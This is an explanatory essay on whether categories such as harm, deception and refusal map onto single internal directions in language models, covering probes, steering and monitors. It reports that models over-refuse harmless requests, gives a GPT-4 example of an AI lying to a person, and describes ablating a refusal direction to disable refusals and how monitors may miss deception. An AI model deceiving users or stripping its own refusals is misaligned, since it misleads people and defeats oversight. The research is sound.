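# Whether Human Safety Categories Such as Harm and Deception Map onto Single Representations in Language Models

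## How language models represent concepts, and the early case for single directions

A language model such as ChatGPT turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its reply from them. Researchers with access to the model can read those numbers and change them while the model runs. In much of the safety work that does this, a researcher picks a human word such as "harm", "deception" or "refusal", looks for one signal inside the model that matches it, and uses that signal to monitor or adjust the model. This method assumes that a single matching signal exists. A model may have one signal for harm, but it may also have several, or group requests in ways that don't match the human category.

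When a model refuses a harmless request, its signal for harm does not match what people mean by the word. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones for *XSTest* and put them to several chat models. Asked where to buy a can of coke, Meta's Llama 2 replied that the question contained "a harmful and illegal request". With its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the questions, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%.

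The model may have refused the request about the soft drink without mistaking it for the drug. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied such refusals in chat models of the Llama and Qwen families. At the end of the user's request, the internal numbers for wrongly refused requests resembled those for harmless requests that the models answered. Just before the reply began, they resembled those for harmful requests that the models refused. So the models refused requests that their internal state had marked as harmless. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) saw something similar in a newer Llama model. The internal numbers for wrongly refused translation requests, for example, lay among those for translation requests that the model answered. A monitor that used the refusal signal to detect harm would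 raise a false alarm on all these wrongly refused requests.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The harmless programming question "How can I kill a Python process?" is about eight tokens long. In a chat, the software adds a few more tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.

Each token starts as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the Llama model that Maskey and colleagues studied. The list passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention adds information from earlier tokens, and a small network processes the token by itself and adds the result. Layers only add to the list, so it is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

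An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, labels activations by layer and token position. Position matters because attention cannot draw on later tokens. The activation at "kill" therefore cannot reflect the word "process", which comes after it, but the activation at the question mark can.

### Directions, probes and interventions

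An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space. An activation's score on a direction is its projection onto that vector, which measures how far along the direction the point lies. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) retells the classic example from older word models, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gives nearly the same result as subtracting the list for "woman" from the list for "man", so the shared difference works as a direction for gender.

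The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases and holds that models store concepts as directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) expresses this as *h* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ, where *h* is an activation and each *c* is the vector for one concept present. The hypothesis does not hold for every concept. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A direction that holds on one set of examples may also fail on another. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

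The simplest way to find a direction is difference in means. A researcher runs the model on examples that have some property and on examples that lack it, averages the activations of each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

direction = (average with the property) − (average without it)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and that harmful requests averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). The direction would be the difference between the two averages, (4, 0). A new request at (4, 7) would score high on this direction because its first number is high, and its second number would not affect the score.

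A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a model's activation by a weight and adds up the products. Training picks the weights that best separate labelled examples, and these weights define a direction. The result can depend on the choice of labels. Nanda and colleagues (2023), whose work Lee and colleagues describe, trained probes on a model that had learned the board game Othello. Accuracy was only 62–75% when the labels were "black" and "white", but rose to 99% when they were "mine" and "yours". The model did track the board along a direction, but piece colour was the wrong label for it, and the same could happen with "harm".

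Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A probe for harmful requests in *SafeDepth* (2026) reached 0.946. A probe may score this well partly by detecting telltale words. To control for this, an experiment in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) matched the wording of harmful and harmless prompts. A probe on surface wording alone scored 0.54, while probes on two of the model's internal components scored 0.95 and 0.99.

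A good probe shows that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether the model uses it by intervening. In steering, they add a direction to the activations while the model runs. If adding a supposed "French" direction turns English replies into French ones, the direction affects the choice of language. In ablation, they remove a direction. If a model can no longer distinguish favourable film reviews from hostile ones without its "sentiment" direction, it had been relying on that direction.

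Difference in means and ordinary probes find only concepts that someone has labelled, whereas sparse autoencoders are trained without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to represent each activation as a handful of active features from a very large dictionary and to rebuild the activation from them. People name the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they increased its activation, the model wrote more about the bridge. Lee and colleagues also list deception, sycophancy and harmful behaviour among the features from that work.

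### Why one direction per category would be useful

If harm had a single direction, monitoring for it would take almost no extra compute, because the model already computes its activations and scoring one takes a single weighted sum. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) builds such a monitor from the difference between the mean activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. It then scores 10,000 benign requests and sets the alarm at the level that only 1% of them exceed. The common alternative is a second language model that reads every request, but it does not always do better. Zhao and colleagues tested both kinds of monitor on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. On jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, their internal monitor for the model Qwen2 was right 75% of the time, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model,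 was right 17.8% of the time. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) call internal states a promising foundation for detecting harmful content.

A single direction would also make a model's behaviour simple to control. A developer could strengthen or weaken one vector at run time, without retraining the model, and would have a fair idea of which behaviour would change.

Having one vector per category would also help outside auditors, though this benefit gets less attention. An auditor can more easily test, and refute, the claim that a vector at a given layer separates deceptive from honest replies in a given data set than the claim that a model "represents deception". Lee and colleagues argue that claims about linear representations are well defined only when they specify the model, the place inside it, the definition of the feature and the evaluation data. With one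 vector per category, an auditor could state all of this in one line. But if deception had five directions, a monitor built on one of them could pass such an audit and still miss most deception.

### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked whether language models have one representation of truth that covers many topics and sentence forms. Earlier truthfulness probes had failed on basic cases such as sentences with the word "not", which suggested that they were detecting something that only correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore wrote simple, uncontroversial statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger. They added negated versions, and a control set of text that was probable or improbable but neither true nor false. The negated statements help distinguish truth from probability.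 For example, the largest Llama 2 model gives "France" as the most probable continuation of "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false.

Marks and Tegmark first swapped activations between a true statement and a false one, and found that those at the end of the statement strongly affected whether the model labeled it true or false. When they plotted these activations, true and false statements separated clearly within each data set, but the direction of separation sometimes differed between data sets. In the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models represent narrower properties, such as how closely two things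 are associated, and that representations of concepts as general as truth emerge as models get larger.

The transfer results fit that account. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons labelled the Spanish statements with more than 95% accuracy. Probes trained on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth conflict, so plausibility alone cannot explain the transfer.

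Marks and Tegmark also tested steering. They shifted the activations of false statements along a truth direction and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-in-means direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. A standard trained probe on the same data scored only 0.33, although the two classified statements about equally well. Directions that are similarly accurate at classifying a concept can therefore differ greatly in how much they affect the model's output. However, the difference-in-means direction from the probable-text control set, a poor guide to truth, still scored 0.70. Marks and Tegmark note that probability and truth are closely correlated in the Spanish statements they used for this test,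 but they list the result among their unanswered questions.

They concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements linearly. They studied only the Llama 2 family, and their statements were too simple to distinguish truth from closely related properties such as being commonly believed. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) later showed one way such a direction can arise. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model can predict text better by tracking which kind it is processing. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

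### Refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied refusal behaviour in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they looked for a direction that separates harmful from harmless instructions. They counted refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier to judge whether a reply was unsafe. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

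The effect ran both ways in 13 models, which is strong evidence that the direction matters for refusal but weaker evidence that no other direction does. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as closer to an existence proof, and Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues have since found several independent directions that drive refusal (*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2025).

It is also unclear what the direction represents. The two groups of instructions differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them, so averaging over each group mixes the two differences together. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does, and write that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or might not match any concept with a plain name.

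### From refusal to harm, and from falsehood to lying

Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends the finding to reasoning models. Zhao and colleagues note that people often assume the refusal direction also represents harmfulness and use it to predict whether a request is harmful, an understandable assumption because a well-behaved chat model refuses mostly harmful requests and complies with mostly harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues' original paper had already given grounds for doubt. They took harmful requests that a small Qwen model refused and appended text that gets the model to comply. Scores on the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, although the harmful content of the requests had not changed. That result alone does not settle the matter,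 because the added text might also have disrupted the model's representation of harm.

Researchers also framed the truth direction as a lie detector. Marks and Tegmark open their paper with the example of a GPT-4 agent that falsely told a person it had impaired vision so that the person would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Azaria and Mitchell had already titled their 2023 paper on truthfulness probes *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. In an appendix, however, Marks and Tegmark exclude both deception and obedience from what they mean by truth. By their definition, a model that says Paris is in Egypt because it was instructed to answer incorrectly has still produced a false sentence. The experimenters supplied the statements in their data, and none were meant to mislead anyone. A direction found in such data can identify "Paris is in Egypt" as false, but it may or may not respond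 when a model writes its own falsehood in order to deceive. A model can also mislead using only true sentences.

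## What it would mean for a safety category to have one representation

A researcher who reports that a model has a representation of deception could be making any of four claims:

- Detection: one direction separates every kind of deceptive reply from honest ones.
- Transfer: a direction found on one kind of deception also works on the other kinds.
- Control: adding or subtracting one direction makes the model more or less deceptive in every case.
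- Removal: after a researcher deletes the direction, a probe can no longer read the category and the model no longer acts on it.

Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates claims about what a model represents with claims about what it uses. Park and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical case for connecting the two. They proved that, under a suitable way of measuring angles, the direction that measures a concept and the direction that changes it can be unified. But the proof covers only a model's last layer, and researchers mostly probe and steer the middle layers.

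### How the four claims come apart

Suppose that each activation has two numbers, with honest replies at (0, 0), lies about facts at (2, 2), and lies about the model's own plans at (2, −2). The direction (1, 0) detects both kinds of lie, because it gives each a score of 2 and honest replies a score of 0. But if a researcher compares honest replies only with lies about facts, the difference in means is (2, 2). On that direction, a lie about plans scores 2 × 2 + 2 × (−2) = 0, the same as an honest reply, so the direction does not transfer to lies about plans. Two laboratories could study this model and disagree about whether it has one deception direction or two, because only one of them included both kinds of lie in the data it used to find the direction.

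Early truth probes failed in a similar way. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe their tests of Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences. They therefore argue that a belief representation should be accurate, give consistent answers when someone rewords or combines sentences, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model writes. A model that failed the test across subjects might still track truth subject by subject, they note, but it would have no single belief-like representation.

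A direction can also transfer between topics but fail as a single monitor for all of them. For example, harmful weapons requests might score 5 and harmless ones 3, while harmful fraud requests score 2 and harmless ones 0. The direction ranks requests perfectly within each topic (AUROC 1.0), but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud requests will also flag the harmless weapons requests.

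A direction that detects a category does not necessarily control it. The model may not use the information that a probe reads. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) also gives a geometric reason, for image models. A probe needs only a boundary between two groups, but control requires a single shift that turns each example into its counterpart, and two groups can be separable without such a shift. A direction can also control a category but detect it poorly. Marks and Tegmark's direction from probable text is an imperfect example, since it steered truth labels but was a poor guide to truth. A clearer example would be a number that hardly varies on ordinary text, and so can't distinguish one group from another, but that later layers respond to, so that changing it would change the output.

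Removal is harder to achieve than the other three. If a model stored the same signal in two places, either copy could be used to detect lies, but deleting one would leave the other. The category may also need more than one dimension. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) treats a concept with n values as occupying a subspace of n − 1 dimensions. Grammatical number has two values, singular and plural, so erasing it means setting one coordinate to zero for every word. Similarly, a model that distinguishes violent, fraudulent and harmless requests could need two dimensions, and deleting one direction would leave part of the distinction in place. A deletion can also stop a behaviour without removing the category. For example, if refusals depended on a signal present in all requests, including harmless ones, deleting that signal would stop the refusals.

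### Lying, misleading and staying silent

The traditional definition of lying, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) gives it in *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, has four conditions. The speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Whether the statement is actually false does not matter. The entry's examples show how far these properties can separate:

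| Case | Statement false? | Speaker believes it false? | Speaker means to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A politician sincerely but wrongly says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction | Yes | No | No |
| A prisoner in a story by Sartre tells his guards that a comrade is in the cemetery, thinking he is elsewhere, and the comrade turns out to be there | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mary, asked if she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, answers truthfully that he has been ill for two weeks, though she had a date with him last night | No | No | Yes |
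| A servant tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home", a polite formula that both understand | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone keeps quiet so that another person goes on believing something false | No statement | No statement | Yes |

Only the prisoner lies by the traditional definition, even though his statement is true. A monitor using a perfect truth direction would miss him and flag the politician and the servant. A monitor using a direction for statements the speaker disbelieves would flag the prisoner and the servant but miss Mary. To catch Mary and the silent person, a monitor would need something closer to the intention to mislead.

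Researchers disagree about whether deception in language models requires an intention to deceive. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, define deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. Their example is a model that correctly names Intel as the developer of the first commercial microprocessor, but names AMD when the user professes loyalty to AMD. A model that always answers "AMD" is hallucinating under their definition. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, count any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, so an invented citation qualifies regardless of what produced it. Their definition avoids the question of whether a model can intend anything. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, accepts such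 a definition for classifying risks but finds it too coarse for identifying mechanisms.

The choice decides which examples go into a probe's training data. Shi and colleagues describe a model that wrongly tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the facts. It may have seen the negative evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief helps it achieve. The model's internal state may differ across these cases even though its statement is the same. In the last case, Shi and colleagues expect the model to represent the correct answer, the user's beliefs, and the advantage of misleading the user.

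Their taxonomy also classifies deception by its object (what it is about) and its mechanism (how it works). The seven objects are the outside world and the model's own confidence, reasoning, sources, capabilities, future commitments and objectives. The three mechanisms are asserting something false (fabrication), leaving out something relevant (omission), and misleading with true statements, as Mary did (pragmatic distortion). Misleading output about the first five objects can be strategic or a side effect of training, while for commitments and objectives it can only be strategic. Together, these distinctions give 36 kinds of deception.

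Existing tests cover this range unevenly. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test fabrication, but only 18% test omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion, none as its main subject. Even if a direction did well on all 50, that would be little evidence that it captures deception by true statements. A model may not need a separate representation for each of the 36 kinds, though, because Shi and colleagues derived them from the research literature and a model might treat many of them alike.

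### Four meanings of harm

Harm is less well defined in this literature than deception. "Harmful" can describe a topic, a request, an outcome or a breach of policy. The two categories also overlap only in part. Under the labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), openly helping with a harmful act does not make a reply deceptive.

A medical student who asks how nerve agents affect the body raises a harmful topic but makes a harmless request. Someone who asks for a message to trick a pensioner out of her savings makes a harmful request, even if the model refuses and no one loses money. A parent who asks about a child's medicine makes a harmless request, but a wrong dose in the reply could seriously harm the child. Breaking a policy is also different from causing harm. One developer may forbid its model from endorsing political candidates, even though a single endorsement might hurt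 no one, while another developer may allow it.

These meanings also differ in how much information about them is available when the model computes an activation. The prompt gives the topic and much of the request. The outcome depends on what people do with the reply, so the model can at most predict it. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model, so a direction that once matched the policy may stop matching it. Zhao and colleagues found their harmfulness direction by comparing requests, so it would be risky to expect that direction to flag the wrong dose.

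### Whether models share human categories

One school of thought expects models to arrive at roughly human concepts because the world favours them. This is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth developed. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give its most exact form. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each one's variable must account for everything that the two observations have in common. Alice can be sure that her variable Λ is computable from Bob's, whatever his is, only if it meets two conditions:

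mediation: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

Mediation means that for someone who knows Λ, one observation adds nothing about the other. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where the observations are two distant portions of the gas. The temperature can be worked out from either portion, so it is information they share, and Bob's variable must contain it. Without redundancy the guarantee fails, because Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his hidden variable, and Alice's would then have to be computable from that observation alone. The theorem also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

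Such variables do not always exist, and deception is a doubtful candidate. An observer cannot tell from Mary's answer alone that it is deceptive and has to combine it with where she was the night before, so redundancy fails. A speaker's general honesty might come closer to qualifying, since many separate statements could each reveal it. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that Alice's variable can be computed from Bob's, so a model could have the full human concept without storing it along one direction.

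The evidence for convergence comes from comparisons between models, whose representations seem to grow more alike as the models improve. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks get inflated similarity scores. After they corrected for this, the overall convergence largely disappeared, but the models still agreed on which examples were close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can make convergence disappear, so the question remains open. Even if two models agree, that is little evidence that either model's boundary for harm matches the one people use.

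The better argument for expecting language models to share human safety concepts is that they learn from human text, and people write constantly about promises and lies. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that shared data and similar pressures produce similar concepts, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies, but describes the resemblance as fragile. Image classifiers label apples as people do until someone makes a barely visible change to the picture, after which they may label it a toaster with high confidence. A model's concept of deception could likewise match the human one on ordinary examples but differ on replies that training has optimised to get past a monitor.

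Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the opposite premise, that people and machines divide up the world differently. Their best evidence is that Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts new to people from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that researchers who look for human concepts in a model tend to find them. They would give a model's sentiment-like signal its own name as a reminder that it may differ from what people call sentiment. People can also use new words to instruct models. Hewitt and colleagues taught a language model a new word for a length constraint, without changing its existing weights, and used the word in prompts to control the length of its replies.

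AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, whereas language models learn from people's writing, so the chess result may not carry over. New words may not always be necessary either. For the Othello probes, replacing one pair of ordinary words with another was enough. Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing language can probably describe any concept, but argue that long descriptions are hard to use and combine. They also expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people. For a monitor, a poor match with the word "deception" may therefore be a problem with the label.

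The human categories may also be loose collections of different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no definition of lying is universally accepted, and that philosophers dispute whether lying requires a statement at all. Some count deliberate silence as lying, and others count true but misleading statements. If a model represents silence and false assertion separately, its representations match a distinction that many careful people also make, which is hard to call a defect. The same applies to a model that represents harmful topics separately from harmful requests.

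The best reply is that Mary, the prisoner and the silent person all try to leave someone with a false belief, which is what the user of a monitor cares about. A model could represent this shared element as well as the differences. In the invented model with lies at (2, 2) and (2, −2), the first number is 2 for every lie, and the second differs between the two kinds. Finding that a model separates kinds of deception therefore doesn't show that it lacks a common signal.

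## How to test whether a concept has one representation or several

In the invented model, we can see directly that the first number of every lie is 2. Real models have no such easily read coordinates, so researchers estimate directions from a limited number of examples. They then compare the estimates, test them on other kinds of examples, or use them to intervene on the model. Each of these tests can suggest one representation when the model has two, or two when it has one.

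### Comparing two directions

The quickest test is the cosine similarity between two directions *u* and *v*, for example those for fraud and for violence:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

The cosine similarity between two categories' directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A fairly high value is weak evidence of a shared representation, because subtracting the same baseline from both categories can produce it. Suppose the model's representations of fraud requests average (1, 0, 0), those of violent requests (0, 1, 0) and those of benign requests (0, 0, 1), so that the three groups have nothing in common. Subtracting the benign average from the other two gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and the cosine between these is 0.5. Any three equally spaced averages give the same result, because they form an equilateral triangle,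 whose sides meet at 60 degrees. Requests about poetry and tax law would therefore also give 0.5 if their averages were as far from the benign average as from each other.

A researcher can avoid this by giving each category its own baseline, such as harmless questions about money for fraud and harmless questions about boxing for violence. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) took six categories of moral content, such as care and fairness, and paired each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The average cosine between the six directions was 0.26. The same procedure gave 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts, so the procedure alone does not explain the similarity. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the moral categories might still share emotional charge rather than morality.

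Because each direction has its own baseline, subtracting the violence direction from the fraud direction also shows how the two kinds of harm differ apart from their topics. If the remainder is no larger than sampling noise, the data provide no evidence of a difference.

Sampling noise can also make a single direction look like two. Suppose that one true difference *d* separates harmful from harmless activations, that each activation has 4,000 numbers, and that each number also has random noise with a variance of 1. A researcher averages 32 examples per group. Each average then has an error variance of 1/32 in every dimension, and the difference between two averages has 1/16. Over 4,000 dimensions, the squared length of the error comes to 250. The errors from two independent samples are nearly orthogonal, so two estimates of the same direction have an expected cosine of about

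|*d*|² / (|*d*|² + 250)

If |*d*|² is 250, the cosine is 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 can therefore come from unrelated categories that share a baseline, or from identical categories measured with too few examples.

High accuracy does not rule out this problem. If |*d*|² were 250, either estimate would rank new examples almost perfectly. If it were 28, the two estimates would have a cosine of 0.1, yet each would still reach an AUROC of about 0.88. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, found a similar gap between agreement and accuracy in real models. They used pairs of pleased and annoyed messages, repeatedly split the topics into two halves, and estimated a sentiment direction from each half. At the last token, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.74 to 0.87 for English but only 0.10 to 0.40 for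 Yoruba. In the model with the lowest Yoruba agreement, a probe still classified 62.5% of messages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Such split halves also show how high a cosine between two categories could be. If the halves agree at *r*₁ for one category and *r*₂ for the other, then even categories with identical true directions should reach only about

ceiling = √(*g*(*r*₁) × *g*(*r*₂)), where *g*(*r*) = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

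The function *g* corrects for each half having only half the data. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) analyses a similar correction in neuroscience. In the example above, the agreement between halves of 16 would be 1/3 and the ceiling would be 0.5, so a cosine of 0.5 between two categories would be as high as the noise allows. Said and colleagues warn that the ceiling is not a strict limit. Directions from messages translated into English and back exceeded it in all 15 comparisons with the originals, and the two sets were not independent samples.

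No fixed number of examples is enough for every concept. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), directions from small samples approached a reference direction from 500 pairs at rates that varied notably between data sets. Reblitz-Richardson resampled 32 training pairs per category with replacement and counted a direction as stable if the resampled directions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. This check is more lenient than a split because every resample reuses the original examples. In the noise example, resampled difference-in-means directions would have an average cosine of about 0.82 with the original, although directions from two fresh samples have a cosine of only 0.5 with each other.

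A direction can also be reproducible but measure the wrong thing. In one model tested on Yoruba, with activations averaged over all tokens, Said and colleagues found a direction that agreed at 0.94 between halves of the data, but its overlap with a direction for sentence length was 0.997.

### Many directions fit the same data

Different methods give different directions, so more examples would not settle whether a concept has one representation or several. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's. Three methods were used to predict, from a Llama model's activations, which instruction it would follow. At their best layers, a difference in means was right 81% of the time, a version of it adjusted for noise 97%, and a trained probe 92%. Yet the average cosines between their directions, ignoring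 sign, were only 0.02 to 0.30. A researcher who used one method for fraud and another for violence could easily mistake the difference between methods for two representations.

A small example shows why the methods disagree. Suppose harmful requests exceed harmless ones by 1 on each of two numbers, but the noise has a variance of 1 on the first number and 100 on the second. The difference in means is (1, 1). The best linear detector almost ignores the noisy second number and is proportional to (1, 0.01). In general, this detector is

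*w* = Σ⁻¹*d*

where *d* is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, Σ estimated from the data has no inverse. The researcher then has to add a correction, and the direction depends on its size.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous range of directions between these two for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They compared steering directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection was. The best detector and the best steering vector for a single concept can therefore be different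 vectors.

The model's behaviour may not pick out a unique direction either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short argument. For small changes, adding a vector *v* to an activation changes the model's output scores by approximately *Jv*, where the matrix *J* describes the effect of all later layers. If some other vector *v*₀ has no effect, then

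*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*

and *v* + *v*₀ steers the model just as *v* does. The matrix *J* changes from prompt to prompt, however, so full equivalence requires a *v*₀ that has no effect on any of them.

For five traits in two models, Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the difference-in-means vector with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the measured differences in their effects were small. Two vectors that barely steer the model would also have similar effects, so the result is informative only for vectors with a clear effect compared with no steering. The two sentiment vectors in Llama, which had the cosine of −0.54, point in partly opposite directions, and weak steering is one possible reason they seemed to act alike.

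Orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two orthogonal refusal directions and found that activations in later layers also became less similar to the other direction. They therefore propose a stricter test, in which two directions count as independent only if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. This comes closer to testing for separate mechanisms than measuring the cosine between the two directions does, because it includes the effects of the layers in between.

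### Transfer and pooled training

In a transfer test, a researcher trains a probe on one kind of example, measures its AUROC on another, then repeats the test with the two kinds swapped. High scores both ways show that a single direction can detect both kinds in these data, though each kind may also have its own signal. Low scores do not rule out a shared signal.

Suppose each activation has two numbers. In a data set about facts, lies are at (1, 3) and honest replies at (−1, −3). In a data set about plans, the first number is again 1 for lies and −1 for honest replies, but the second is random noise with a standard deviation of 3. The first number separates lies from honest replies perfectly in both sets. A difference-in-means probe trained on facts, however, has the direction (1, 3) and mostly follows the second number. On plans, its average scores for lies and honest replies differ by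 only 2, while the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 9. Its AUROC is

Φ(2 / (9√2)) ≈ 0.56

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is close to guessing, although the model has a perfect common signal. In the reverse test, a probe trained on plans uses the first number and detects every lie about facts. A large gap between the two transfer scores is therefore a hint that one probe has picked up something extra. If both data sets had such an extra signal, both transfers could fail.

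Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a weighted cosine that predicts transfer much better than the ordinary one. It is called the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(*u*, *v*) = *u*ᵀΣ*v* / √(*u*ᵀΣ*u* × *v*ᵀΣ*v*)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, so dimensions that hardly vary contribute little. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For probes trained on different kinds of truth and lying, it explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. In the example above, the ordinary cosine between the facts probe (1, 3) and the plans probe (1, 0) is 0.32, while the weighted cosine on the plans data is 0.11, which matches the poor transfer. But the weighted cosine is low for the same reason that transfer failed, so it cannot reveal the common signal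 either.

Pooled training, in which one probe learns from all kinds together, can find that signal, but the result depends on the type of probe. In the example, averaging the two differences in means gives the direction (2, 3), which reaches an AUROC of only 0.62 on plans. A probe trained to separate the pooled examples can learn to ignore the second number and rank both sets perfectly. If a pooled probe works where transfer failed, a single direction can detect every kind in the training data, and the poor transfer came from how the earlier probes were trained. Ying and colleagues found this pattern in their tests on truth.

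A pooled probe, trained on several kinds of lie at once, can succeed even if the model has no signal common to them. If lies about facts were at (1, 0), lies about plans at (0, 1) and honest replies at (0, 0), a probe with direction (1, 1) would detect both kinds by adding two separate signals. Leaving one kind of lie out of the training data and testing the probe on it can help distinguish these cases. A probe that uses a common signal should still detect the missing kind, while one that adds separate signals should fail unless it happens to include the right one. If a pooled probe fails where separate probes succeed, that is evidence against a common linear detector, provided that the pooled probe had enough examples of each kind.

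A probe may also transfer between two data sets because they share a clue in their wording. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' study of conflicting instructions, a classifier given only which instructions were in conflict and how they were phrased was right 80% of the time, so they compared their best probe's 97% accuracy with 80% instead of 50%. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 50%. This ruled out a fault in the training procedure but would not have revealed a clue in the wording. Using the same wording and length for every category removes the most obvious clues.

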